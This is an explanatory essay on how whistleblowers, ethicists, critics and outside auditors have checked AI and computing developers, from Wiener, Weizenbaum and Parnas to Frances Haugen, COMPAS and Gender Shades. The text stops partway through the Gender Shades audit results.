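# Ethicists, whistleblowers and critics as a check on AI developers

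## Why AI developers are hard to check, and how whistleblowing works

Ethicists, whistleblowers and outside critics act as an informal check on the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). They audit products, organise protests, leak documents, resign, testify to legislatures and publish what they know. Regulators, courts and company boards provide formal checks, but they often learn of a problem only because somebody closer to it spoke up. Individual scientists have objected to uses of computing since the late 1940s, but organised challenges to AI companies mostly date from 2016 onward. Since about 2023, these challenges have focused on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

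AI developers are hard to judge from outside because they build and test their models in private. A developer trains a model on huge amounts of text, images and other data. Staff test and adjust it repeatedly, and managers decide whether to release it. An outsider sees only the released model and whatever the company chooses to publish about it. Anyone can question a released model, and outside researchers have found a good deal of error and bias that way. But they cannot question a model that the company runs only internally, read test results that it left out of its published report, or learn of an accident that staff fixed quietly.

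Outside researchers can test a car on the road, but they have no equivalent test for an AI model that has never left its developer's servers. Volkswagen wrote software that held down its diesel cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. The code was proprietary, so regulators could not simply read it, but in 2014 researchers found the discrepancy by driving a few of the cars on public roads with measuring equipment on board.

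In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) add that the technology and culture of these companies change fast and that few outsiders understand either. They conclude that employees can detect risks far better than a hypothetical regulator could. The guide comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders and exists to promote whistleblowing, so this conclusion is unsurprising, but it is hard to dispute that employees have better access. Companies do have good reasons for some of their secrecy, since a competitor could copy their methods and a detailed account of a dangerous capability might help someone misuse it.

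### Who does the checking

An in-house ethicist is someone a developer employs to study or limit the harm its systems may do. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the company who can act on it. A critic challenges the developer in public, with or without inside knowledge. An independent evaluator is an outside organisation that tests the developer's models or investigates its incidents.

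| | Can see | Depends on | Can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house ethicist | Internal data, plans and unreleased models, as far as managers allow | The employer, for salary, access and permission to publish | Job, influence, unvested shares |
| Whistleblower | Whatever the job happened to reveal | Lawyers, and a regulator, legislator or journalist willing to act | Job, shares, career, sometimes a work visa |
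| Critic | Released products and public documents, plus leaks | Readers, funders, a university or other employer | Funding, reputation, the cost of a lawsuit |
| Independent evaluator | What the developer agrees to show, often under a confidentiality contract | The developer, for access and sometimes fees | Future access and business |

The same person often holds several of these positions in turn. An ethicist who reports a skipped test becomes a whistleblower, and may become a critic after resigning. The people who can see the most inside a developer also depend on it for their income. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures in which median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in shares or similar equity. Foreign staff who lose their job may also lose the right to stay in the country.

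The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of the choice facing an unhappy member of an organisation. The member can leave (exit), as when a customer changes brands or an employee quits, or stay and try to change things by complaint or argument (voice). A believable threat to leave gives a complaint more force, but where leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained loudest, tend to leave first. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice time to work.

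Hirschman also saw that nobody can fully exit from a public harm. An engineer who quits over an unsafe model can still be harmed by it once the company releases it, so she has a reason to stay and argue, or to leave and keep arguing in public. If she stays, her colleagues may learn to discount her objections. Hirschman's example was the Johnson administration during the Vietnam War, where officials who doubted the war became recognised as its resident doubters. Their colleagues could then predict their objections and discount them, while the doubters felt they had done their duty. Critics of AI companies make a similar charge when they accuse a company of "ethics washing", which means using ethics staff or principles to look responsible without accepting any constraint from them.

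Whistleblowing is a form of voice, often directed at someone outside the organisation who has power over it. A contract can restrict it even after an employee leaves. Until 2024, OpenAI's departure agreements put former employees' vested equity at risk if they criticised the company.

### How a claim works

Most whistleblower statutes let people claim compensation if they suffer retaliation for a report, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of pay. The statutes do not usually oblige anyone to act on the report, which is why Ganz and Koch insist that an agency with the power to act matters as much as the protection. The examples here come from the United States, where most frontier developers are headquartered.

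Trevor Murray's case shows the parts of a whistleblower claim. Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports to investors reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that people on the trading side were pressing him to slant the reports. UBS dismissed him in 2012, citing cost cuts. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

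A whistleblower's report must first be about something a statute covers. Sarbanes-Oxley covers several kinds of fraud and breaches of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, and Murray's complaint qualified. Other statutes cover pollution, aviation safety or fraud against the government. The statute must also cover the person making the claim. Employees nearly always qualify, but contractors, volunteers and outside testers may not. Ganz and Koch describe a further problem for AI safety staff, which lawyers call duty speech. If a person's job is to find risks, the employer may argue that reporting one was ordinary work and therefore not protected.

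Legal protection also depends on whom the whistleblower tells. Murray told his supervisor, which was enough under Sarbanes-Oxley but would not have been enough under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In 2018 the Supreme Court limited that act's more generous remedies to people who had reported to the SEC. Going to the press is riskier still. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a newspaper, because journalists are not among the recipients Sarbanes-Oxley lists. Advocates are unsure whether to seek protection for public disclosure. In the PDF edition of their guide, Ganz and Koch advise against asking US legislators for it because it would be unprecedented. In the web edition, they write that an excellent bill would include it, at least for imminent danger to public health and safety.

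Whistleblower protection usually depends on reasonable belief, which means a reasonable person with similar expertise, in the same circumstances, would also have believed there was wrongdoing. A claimant who makes an honest mistake can therefore still be protected.

Last, the employee must connect the report with the retaliation, and the outcome often depends on the burden of proof. Under the "contributing factor" standard, the employee must show that the report more likely than not played some part in the employer's decision, even if it wasn't the main reason. The employer can still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously in Murray's case that an employee does not also have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. A year later, thirteen years after Murray lost his job,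 the appeals court threw out his jury verdict for a second time because of the wording of the jury instructions.

Confidentiality contracts complicate whistleblowing. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity from trade-secret claims to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employees may not know this, or may not want to test it. Van Loo (2026) argues in *A Public Calling for Private Employees* that companies use trade-secret law, non-disclosure agreements and internal policies to frighten staff away from regulators.

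### When the danger is legal

The main difficulty for AI whistleblowers is that many whistleblower laws protect only reports of a "violation of law". Suppose an engineer learns that her company has cut the safety tests on a new model from two months to one week to beat a rival, and she thinks this is reckless. If no statute requires the tests, she has no violation to report, and under those laws her employer could dismiss her for complaining. Ganz and Koch note that only a few states also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health and safety", which would cover her better. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and other AI-specific statutes have begun to protect reports about the most extreme risks.

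Van Loo describes a similar pattern across the economy. Protection is strongest when a report helps shareholders, for instance by exposing embezzlement or securities fraud. It is weak when an employee objects to something harmful but profitable, because colleagues may see the objection as an attack on the company. Most worries about AI safety involve conduct that is profitable for the company.

Lawyers can sometimes get around this by using the company's own statements. If the engineer's employer had told investors that it always tests for two months, the shortened test might be evidence that the statement was misleading, and securities law would apply. This works only where the company has made a specific promise, and the complaint is then about disclosure rather than danger.

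### Evidence from corporate fraud

The best data on whether insiders expose wrongdoing come from fraud cases. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) asked who first brought the large American frauds of 1996 to 2004 to light. According to the study's 2009 draft, they began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept only those against US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They then excluded cases dismissed by courts, settlements under $3 million and other doubtful suits, which left 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they read around 800 news articles to find the person or organization that first set events in motion. By this test, the Enron whistleblower was the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the executive the press later celebrated.

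People or organizations outside the company's own governance exposed 152 of the frauds, and no single group dominated. Employees, whom the study counts as external to that governance, exposed 17 percent of these, short sellers 14.5 percent, the media and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors about 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. The employees' share may be too low, since a secret tip to a reporter would count as a discovery by the media.

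In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported dismissal, resignation under pressure or a drastic change of duties after speaking up. The percentages imply that this was only 14 people out of 17. The true risk is probably higher, because anyone who expected worse would have kept quiet.

Money seems to have mattered more than legal protection. A federal law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep 15 to 30 percent of the money the government recovers, and it applies especially to health care. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry and 14 percent in others. After Sarbanes-Oxley strengthened protection against dismissal, the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18 to 13 percent. Dyck and colleagues read this as a sign that the protection did not bring more people forward. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because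 the auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent over the same period, and the employees' share could have fallen even if they exposed as many frauds as before.

The other main source is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). Investigators each described the largest case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025, and 2,402 of the 10,276 responses were usable. Tips uncovered 43 percent of these frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit.

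AIWI relies on an older version of these numbers. Ganz and Koch write that whistleblower protections "surface 40% of fraud", against 16.5 percent for internal audits. These figures match the ACFE's *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016), but the report's 39.1 percent covers tips from everyone, including customers, vendors and competitors, and employees supplied about half of those tips.

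| How the fraud came to light | Ganz and Koch | ACFE, 2016 | ACFE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips from anyone | 40% | 39.1% | 43% |
| Tips from employees (calculated) | not given | about 20% | about 24% |
| Internal audit | 16.5% | 16.5% | 15% |
| Management review | not given | 13.4% | 13% |

The calculated row is approximate because respondents could name more than one source for a tip and some tips were anonymous. Employees still rank ahead of internal audit in both years, so AIWI's broader point holds, although the number is about half what it claims. The survey cannot support the word "protections" because it records tips without testing whether a law led people to give them.

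In the 2016 edition, 7.4 percent of all whistleblowers reported first to law enforcement or a regulator, compared with 20.4 percent when the suspect was an executive. Executives make the decisions about releasing frontier models, so an internal hotline that reports to an executive may be of limited use for concerns about those decisions.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to AI. The ACFE survey covers fraud against the employer, where reporting it helps the owners. Fraud also leaves evidence in invoices and ledgers, so an investigator can later establish whether money went missing. A warning that a model might help someone build a weapon, or might escape its developer's control, is a forecast. Competent colleagues with the same test results may disagree about it, and the warning is not proved wrong if nothing happens. The reasonable-belief standard is harder to apply when experts disagree.

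Both studies also start from frauds that were eventually confirmed or ended in a sizeable settlement, so neither can supply a rate of false alarms. Other evidence on false alarms is thin. Dyck and colleagues found a lower proportion of frivolous shareholder suits in health care, where rewards were available, than elsewhere. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects above a $1 million threshold, and *The SEC Whistleblower Program Is Dominating Regulatory Enforcement*, a critical commentary, contends that these rewards have swamped the agency with tips it can do little with. The problem could be worse for disputed risks, because a regulator can do much more with a checkable fact, such as a test that the company reported but never ran, than with an insider's fear.

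### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen, the best-known technology whistleblower of recent years, relied on checkable facts of this kind. She joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager working on political misinformation. In December 2020, soon after the US election, the company broke up the civic integrity group where she worked, and around that time she began talking to Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. Over the next few months she copied tens of thousands of pages from Facebook's internal network, where staff could read much of other teams' research. She approached Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit legal group, in the spring of 2021 and left the company in May.

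Haugen's lawyers needed a violation of law. Designing a product that made some teenagers feel worse was not obviously illegal, so they turned to what Facebook had told its investors. In at least eight complaints to the SEC, they compared public statements by the company and its executives with internal documents that seemed to contradict them. The complaints gave the SEC a reason to investigate and gave Haugen the legal protection that comes with reporting to the agency, though that protection did not clearly cover what she had given the *Journal*.

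The newspaper began its series in mid-September 2021. One article described a programme that exempted millions of prominent users from normal enforcement of the rules. Another quoted an internal slide according to which Instagram, which Facebook owned, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Haugen identified herself on the television programme *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. Her lawyers also gave Congress redacted copies of documents. A group of news organisations obtained these copies and published many more stories. She then gave evidence to the British and European parliaments.

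Facebook replied that she and the press had misread the research. It said that the one-in-three figure applied to girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and that on eleven of the twelve problems in the survey, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. This was a fair correction to the headline, but the survey measured what teenagers believed about Instagram, so it could not show whether Instagram actually helped or hurt them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, also warned that attacking companies for studying their own effects would teach them that it was safer not to do the research.

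Some things did change. Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram before Haugen appeared in public. Its Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its content decisions, said that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about the programme for prominent users. State attorneys general opened an investigation that November, and in October 2023 more than forty of them sued the company, by then renamed Meta, over harm to young users. The European Union passed an online safety law in 2022 and Britain passed one in 2023, but both were already being drafted before Haugen spoke, and her influence on them is hard to measure.

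Haugen's disclosures led to much less in Washington. The SEC announced no enforcement action on her complaints in the three years that followed. The Senate passed a bill on children's online safety by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but it lapsed when the House did not take it up. Haugen fared better than most of the employees in the fraud studies. She had resigned before anyone knew what she had done, and she told the *New York Times* that gains on cryptocurrency had left her financially secure. Facebook responded quickly to her disclosures in October 2021 by closing some of its internal discussion groups on platform safety to staff who did not work in the area, which made it harder for a future whistleblower to see what she had seen.

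## Scientists who objected before AI was an industry, 1947 to 2015

The first well-known objector in computing was Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). During the Second World War he wrote a paper for a government defence committee, and a researcher at an aircraft company later asked him for a copy to use in a project on guided missiles. Wiener refused in a letter, which the *Atlantic Monthly* published in 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*.

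### Norbert Wiener

Scientists customarily shared their work with anyone who seriously asked for it, but Wiener thought Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown this was no longer harmless. He wrote that the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted to use it. He knew that refusing to share the paper would stop nothing, because the government owned it and a determined engineer could find a copy. He called the protest pro forma and used it to put the question of sharing work to other scientists. He added that he did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

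Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the Trotskyist weekly *Labor Action*, called Wiener's refusal honourable but "of limited utility". Wiener's best-known wartime report, on the mathematics of prediction, came out as an ordinary book in 1949. He also overstated his case by writing that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, since armies soon used them to shoot down aircraft. The protest did little visible harm to his career. He was already eminent, kept his post at MIT and received the National Medal of Science in 1964, according to the biographical note in his *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

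Wiener soon acknowledged that withholding papers would not work as a general policy. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, he wrote that scientists who suppressed the new techniques would only leave them to the least responsible engineers. He instead warned trade union officials that automatic machinery would threaten factory jobs. They listened sympathetically but did not take the matter further.

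Wiener's most lasting warning was about the machines themselves. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that a machine can do only what its maker put into it and so must stay under its maker's control. His main example was a program that played checkers. It scored each possible move by adding up weighted quantities, such as pieces gained and freedom to move. From time to time it stopped to work out which weights would have best fitted the wins in the record of past games, then continued playing with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer.

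Wiener warned that a fast machine may finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing, so an off switch is of little use if nobody knows in time to press it. He also warned that the machine will pursue its goal literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points at the country's expense if the rules of the game did not match the country's interests. He wrote that anyone using such a machine "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

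AI researchers now call this the alignment problem. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, has often quoted the passage, but it is doubtful that Wiener's article shaped the work on AI risk that began decades later. In *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a contributor to LessWrong, a forum where much of that work was discussed, was struck by how closely Wiener's themes matched the forum's own. The similarity suggests that Wiener anticipated the later work, but it is weak evidence that he influenced it.

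### Joseph Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Wiener was mostly reasoning about machines that nobody had built yet. Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, built one in the mid-1960s, and its users alarmed him. His program ELIZA held typed conversations in English. It searched each sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one, split the sentence according to a rule attached to that word, and rearranged the pieces into a reply. "Everybody" ranked above "I", so ELIZA could answer a complaint about everybody by asking who in particular the user had in mind. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's words, because such a therapist can plausibly know nothing about the world.

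Weizenbaum published the method in *ELIZA* (1966) to show readers how simple it was, expecting that once they understood the program, its "magic crumbles away". His secretary had watched him write the program for months, yet after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, the writer Pamela McCorduck saw a visiting computer scientist at Stanford confide in a similar program about his wife and children. In a 1966 passage reproduced by EMHIC Global, three psychiatrists proposed that a computer system could treat "several hundred patients an hour", though they said it would not replace the human therapist.

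These accounts are anecdotal, and some have been tidied up. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), by David Berry of Eliza Archaeology, compares several versions of the famous sample conversation with a "young lady". She hopes to get along with her father in a copy from March 1965, but with her mother in the published text. Berry has not been able to identify the young lady or the secretary.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that what computers can do does not settle what they should do. He saw no limit to how intelligent a computer might become, but he thought it would learn about the world differently from a person, so its intelligence would always be alien in some human matters. Computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and might get some of them right, but "they ought not be given such tasks", because they would decide on grounds that no human should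 accept. He also warned, in a passage Berry quotes in *The Limits of Computation*, that when people defer to a machine, no human is responsible for its output and nobody has a basis for challenging it.

Weizenbaum proposed two tests for work that researchers should avoid or approach with great caution. The first covered projects he called obscene, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, or using a machine in place of a person where the task requires respect, understanding and love. The second covered projects that met no pressing need and had irreversible side effects nobody could fully foresee. He included automatic speech recognition in the second group because he expected governments to use it for eavesdropping. These tests are the weakest part of the book because they depend heavily on the reader's own sense of disgust. In a sympathetic notice, *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's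 Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Buchanan (1976) found them incomplete and subjective.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, was much harsher. In a draft review, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, and he linked the book to the politics of the "new left". Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, compared this to calling someone a "commie". Two days later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), McCarthy agreed to drop the phrase unless he could make it clearer, but he kept his main objection. He asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure that his work was not obscene, and he feared that such talk would help people who wanted the power to approve or forbid research.

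Their real disagreement was over machine psychotherapy. McCarthy thought it premature, but he would test a promising program as doctors test any treatment, for benefit and side effects. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy had also "cured" people. He believed that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects, and that this would damage a whole culture's idea of what a person is. A clinical trial could easily miss that harm, but Weizenbaum had little evidence for it beyond his own observations, and a regulator could not have done much with those.

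Weizenbaum kept his professorship but became a "lonely figure" among computer scientists, according to The Guardian (2023). His book, however, reached its fifteenth German printing in 2020, notes the historian Sarasin (2022), who finds it sweeping and contradictory. Weizenbaum later offered computer scientists a minimal rule: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do" (Fuchs-Kittowski, 2023). McCarthy had already accepted that principle in 1976. Developers did not adopt Weizenbaum's stricter limit. When OpenAI gave its chatbot ChatGPT a voice in September 2023, the company's head of safety compared talking to it to therapy (The New Republic, *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*).

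### David Parnas and missile defence

David Parnas made a case that other engineers could check, whereas McCarthy could treat Weizenbaum's as a matter of taste or politics. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a shield against nuclear missiles. Sensors would find Soviet missiles, computers would tell warheads from decoys, and software would aim the weapons. In 1985 the programme's office put Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, on a panel to advise on that software, for $1,000 a day. He had long worked on military software and had no objection to defence research. He resigned on 28 June and sent the office eight short essays explaining why. *American Scientist* published them that autumn as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

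Parnas began by explaining why all large programs contain errors. An engineer who tests a bridge at a few loads can infer how it will behave at the loads in between, because a small change in load has a small effect. Software has a vast number of separate states, and one mistake can make it fail completely in a state that nobody tried. Programmers therefore make a large program reliable by using it, watching it fail and fixing it.

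SDI's programmers would have needed to know what the targets looked like, but the Soviet Union would design the missiles and decoys and could change them after the software was finished. It could also attack the satellites and communication links, so nobody could predict which computers would still be running. A realistic test would have required something close to a nuclear war, and a simulation would include only the threats its designers had imagined. Programmers sometimes flew out to naval ships by helicopter to fix faulty software, but a missile attack might be over in half an hour, leaving no time for repairs.

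Parnas also went through the proposed remedies, including AI and mathematical proof. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but here nobody could know whether the specification was right. He said that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software, though he did not say it would certainly fail. Without that trust, the United States could not safely give up its own missiles, while the Soviet Union would have to assume that the shield might work and build more missiles.

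The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport group, reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible. They conceded that a tightly centralised system would be too complex, and blamed contractors for planning one. They recommended many loosely connected battle stations, each simple enough to test separately. Parnas answered that the stations would still have to share data to pick out decoys, so the complexity would return. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories cited the telephone network as proof that engineers could build huge, reliable systems. But the network's engineers had debugged it through decades of daily use, without an enemy trying to destroy it. Other defenders said that even an imperfect defence would deter an attacker by making success uncertain. That is a reasonable argument for some missile defence, but deterrence falls short of Reagan's stated aim of making nuclear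 weapons obsolete.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) helped turn this into a public argument. It began with discussions in 1981 at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, among people who feared that a computer error might start a nuclear war. In October 1985 its Boston chapter and MIT's computer science laboratory held a debate in which Parnas and Weizenbaum faced two members of the Eastport group, Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz. CPSR later gave its Norbert Wiener Award to Parnas and then to Weizenbaum. It later campaigned for privacy and against government access to encrypted messages, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center grew out of its Washington office in 1994. CPSR dissolved in 2013.

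Parnas lost a consulting fee but kept his university post. He later wrote that other experts had privately agreed with him but saw SDI as a source of money for good research. He had some effect on the official debate. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, judged that the system had a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in war. But Congress kept funding SDI, and the Clinton administration ended it in its original form only in 1993, after it had cost about $30 billion. The collapse of the Soviet Union, the expense and the slow progress of the weapons explain its end better than the dispute over software does.

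### Critics become founders

By 2010 some people who feared advanced AI had decided to build it themselves, whereas Parnas had refused to help build a system he distrusted. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in London that year with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". When Google bought the company in January 2014, the news site *The Information* reported that DeepMind had insisted on an ethics board to oversee how Google used its technology.

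An ethics board written into DeepMind's sale to Google could have been a stronger check than a letter or a resignation, because the founders had bargaining power before they signed. But Google never published the board's members or powers. In 2019 *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* reported that a confidential agreement gave the board control over any artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) that DeepMind might create. According to later press accounts, the board met only once, in 2015. The founders then spent years asking Google for more legal independence, but the talks ended in 2021 without it. Outsiders cannot trace any decision to the board, and companies that later set up their own ethics boards also had problems.

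Google's purchase also helped bring about OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. They announced OpenAI that December with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, as a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity. In 2017 Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit arm. Brockman and Sutskever reminded him that they had founded OpenAI partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and objected that his terms could make him the dictator instead.

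These emails became public through the later legal fight between Musk and OpenAI, and each side chose the ones that helped it. They are still good evidence of motive, since the founders wrote them privately at the time, but they do not show that founding OpenAI reduced the danger. The founders had promised to share their research widely, but in January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk and the others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. OpenAI gave Google a serious competitor, which may have made both companies move faster. The founders relied on a nonprofit board as a safeguard against their own company, and the board did not test its power over the chief executive until 2023.

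## Outside audits and employee protest, 2016 to 2020

Journalists and academics began measuring the mistakes of systems that courts and police forces already used, while the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI argued over who should control future AI. They ran algorithmic audits, systematic tests of a working system for error, bias or harm, often run without the owner's consent. An auditor needs the system's outputs and an independent record of the right answers, but doesn't need a source inside the company.

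### The COMPAS risk score

COMPAS, software that Northpointe made and sold to courts and prison services across the United States, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It turns 137 answers, some from the defendant and some from criminal records, into a score from 1 to 10. Northpointe kept the exact calculation secret, so in 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, compared the scores with what defendants went on to do.

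According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because it was a large user of COMPAS in a state with strong public-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, when the county mainly used the score to decide whom to release, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4 percent of the matches were wrong.

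The main comparison covered 7,214 people whom the reporters could follow for two years. The reporters counted a medium or high score (5 or above) as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: scored 5 or above, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
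| False negative rate: scored 4 or below, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those who scored 5 or above | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have received a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against black people.

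Northpointe, later renamed equivant, reanalysed the data and "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. The company relied on the last row of the table. A judge who sees a higher-risk score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood was about the same for both races. ProPublica replied that things look very different to defendants, particularly those the software wrongly marked as future criminals.

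Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that both sides could be right. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), she derived a relation that holds for any test that sorts people into two groups:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people with a higher-risk label who reoffend.
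- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who received a low-risk label.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who received a higher-risk label.

The relation comes from counting people. Among 1,000 defendants with a base rate of 0.5, 500 reoffend. With an FNR of 0.35, the test labels 65 percent of those 500, or 325, as higher-risk. With a PPV of 0.6, those 325 are 60 percent of everyone with that label, so about 542 people have it, about 217 of them wrongly. Those 217 are about 43 percent of the 500 who do not reoffend.

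If the base rate drops to 0.4 and the PPV and FNR stay the same, the test catches 260 of 400 reoffenders and wrongly labels about 173 of the other 600 people, so the false positive rate falls to 29 percent. The test catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its label is equally reliable in both, but people who don't reoffend are wrongly labeled much more often in the group with the higher base rate.

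Equalising the error rates makes the test unfair in another way. If the designer set the false positive rate at 36 percent for both groups and kept the false negative rate at 35 percent, a higher-risk label would be right 64 percent of the time in one group and 55 percent in the other. A judge would then have reason to read the same label differently depending on the defendant's race. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect test cannot have equal predictive value and equal rates of both kinds of error. Other researchers proved closely related results at about the same time.

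Critics had complained that ProPublica's cutoff of 5 was too low, but Chouldechova found that large gaps in the error rates remained at a higher cutoff. She also stressed that fairness is an ethical idea, which statistics alone cannot define. The gap in false positives becomes a gap in punishment if a higher-risk label leads to a longer sentence, but a mistaken label may help the person if it leads to drug treatment or job training. ProPublica's measure therefore seems better for decisions about jail, though a court that adopted it would have to accept labels that were more reliable for one group than for another.

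Neither side noticed at first that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up unless they had been rearrested. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. It barely affected the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial gap in those rates remained. A deeper problem is that the records show arrests, and police may arrest black people more readily for the same conduct. Part of the difference in base rates could therefore come from policing, and reanalyzing the same records cannot show how much.

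The audit had a modest effect on the courts. In July 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep considering COMPAS scores in sentencing but required a written warning with each score, including a note that some studies had questioned how the scores classify minority offenders. The audit had more influence on research, since much of the later academic work on algorithmic fairness starts from ProPublica's Broward County data.

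### Gender Shades and the companies it named

Auditors could test face analysis software without a records request because the companies sold access to it online. Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which made Face++. Each product labelled the person in a photograph as male or female.

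Light-skinned people made up 80 percent of one existing test set and 86 percent of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built their own for *Gender Shades*. They used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high proportion of women in parliament and their range of skin colour. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a standard six-point scale.

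The three products were right 88 to 94 percent of the time overall, but they misclassified 20.8 to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this gap. The European photographs tended to be sharper, which might have explained the difference, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only the South African ones. All of the mistakes Microsoft's product made on those photographs were on darker-skinned women.

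Buolamwini and Gebru had sent the results to the companies in December 2017, without naming the competitors, and published them with names the following February. IBM released a new version of its product 66 days after the audit, and Microsoft and Megvii each took about 190 days. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, adding Amazon and a small company called Kairos. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

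| Company | In the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |

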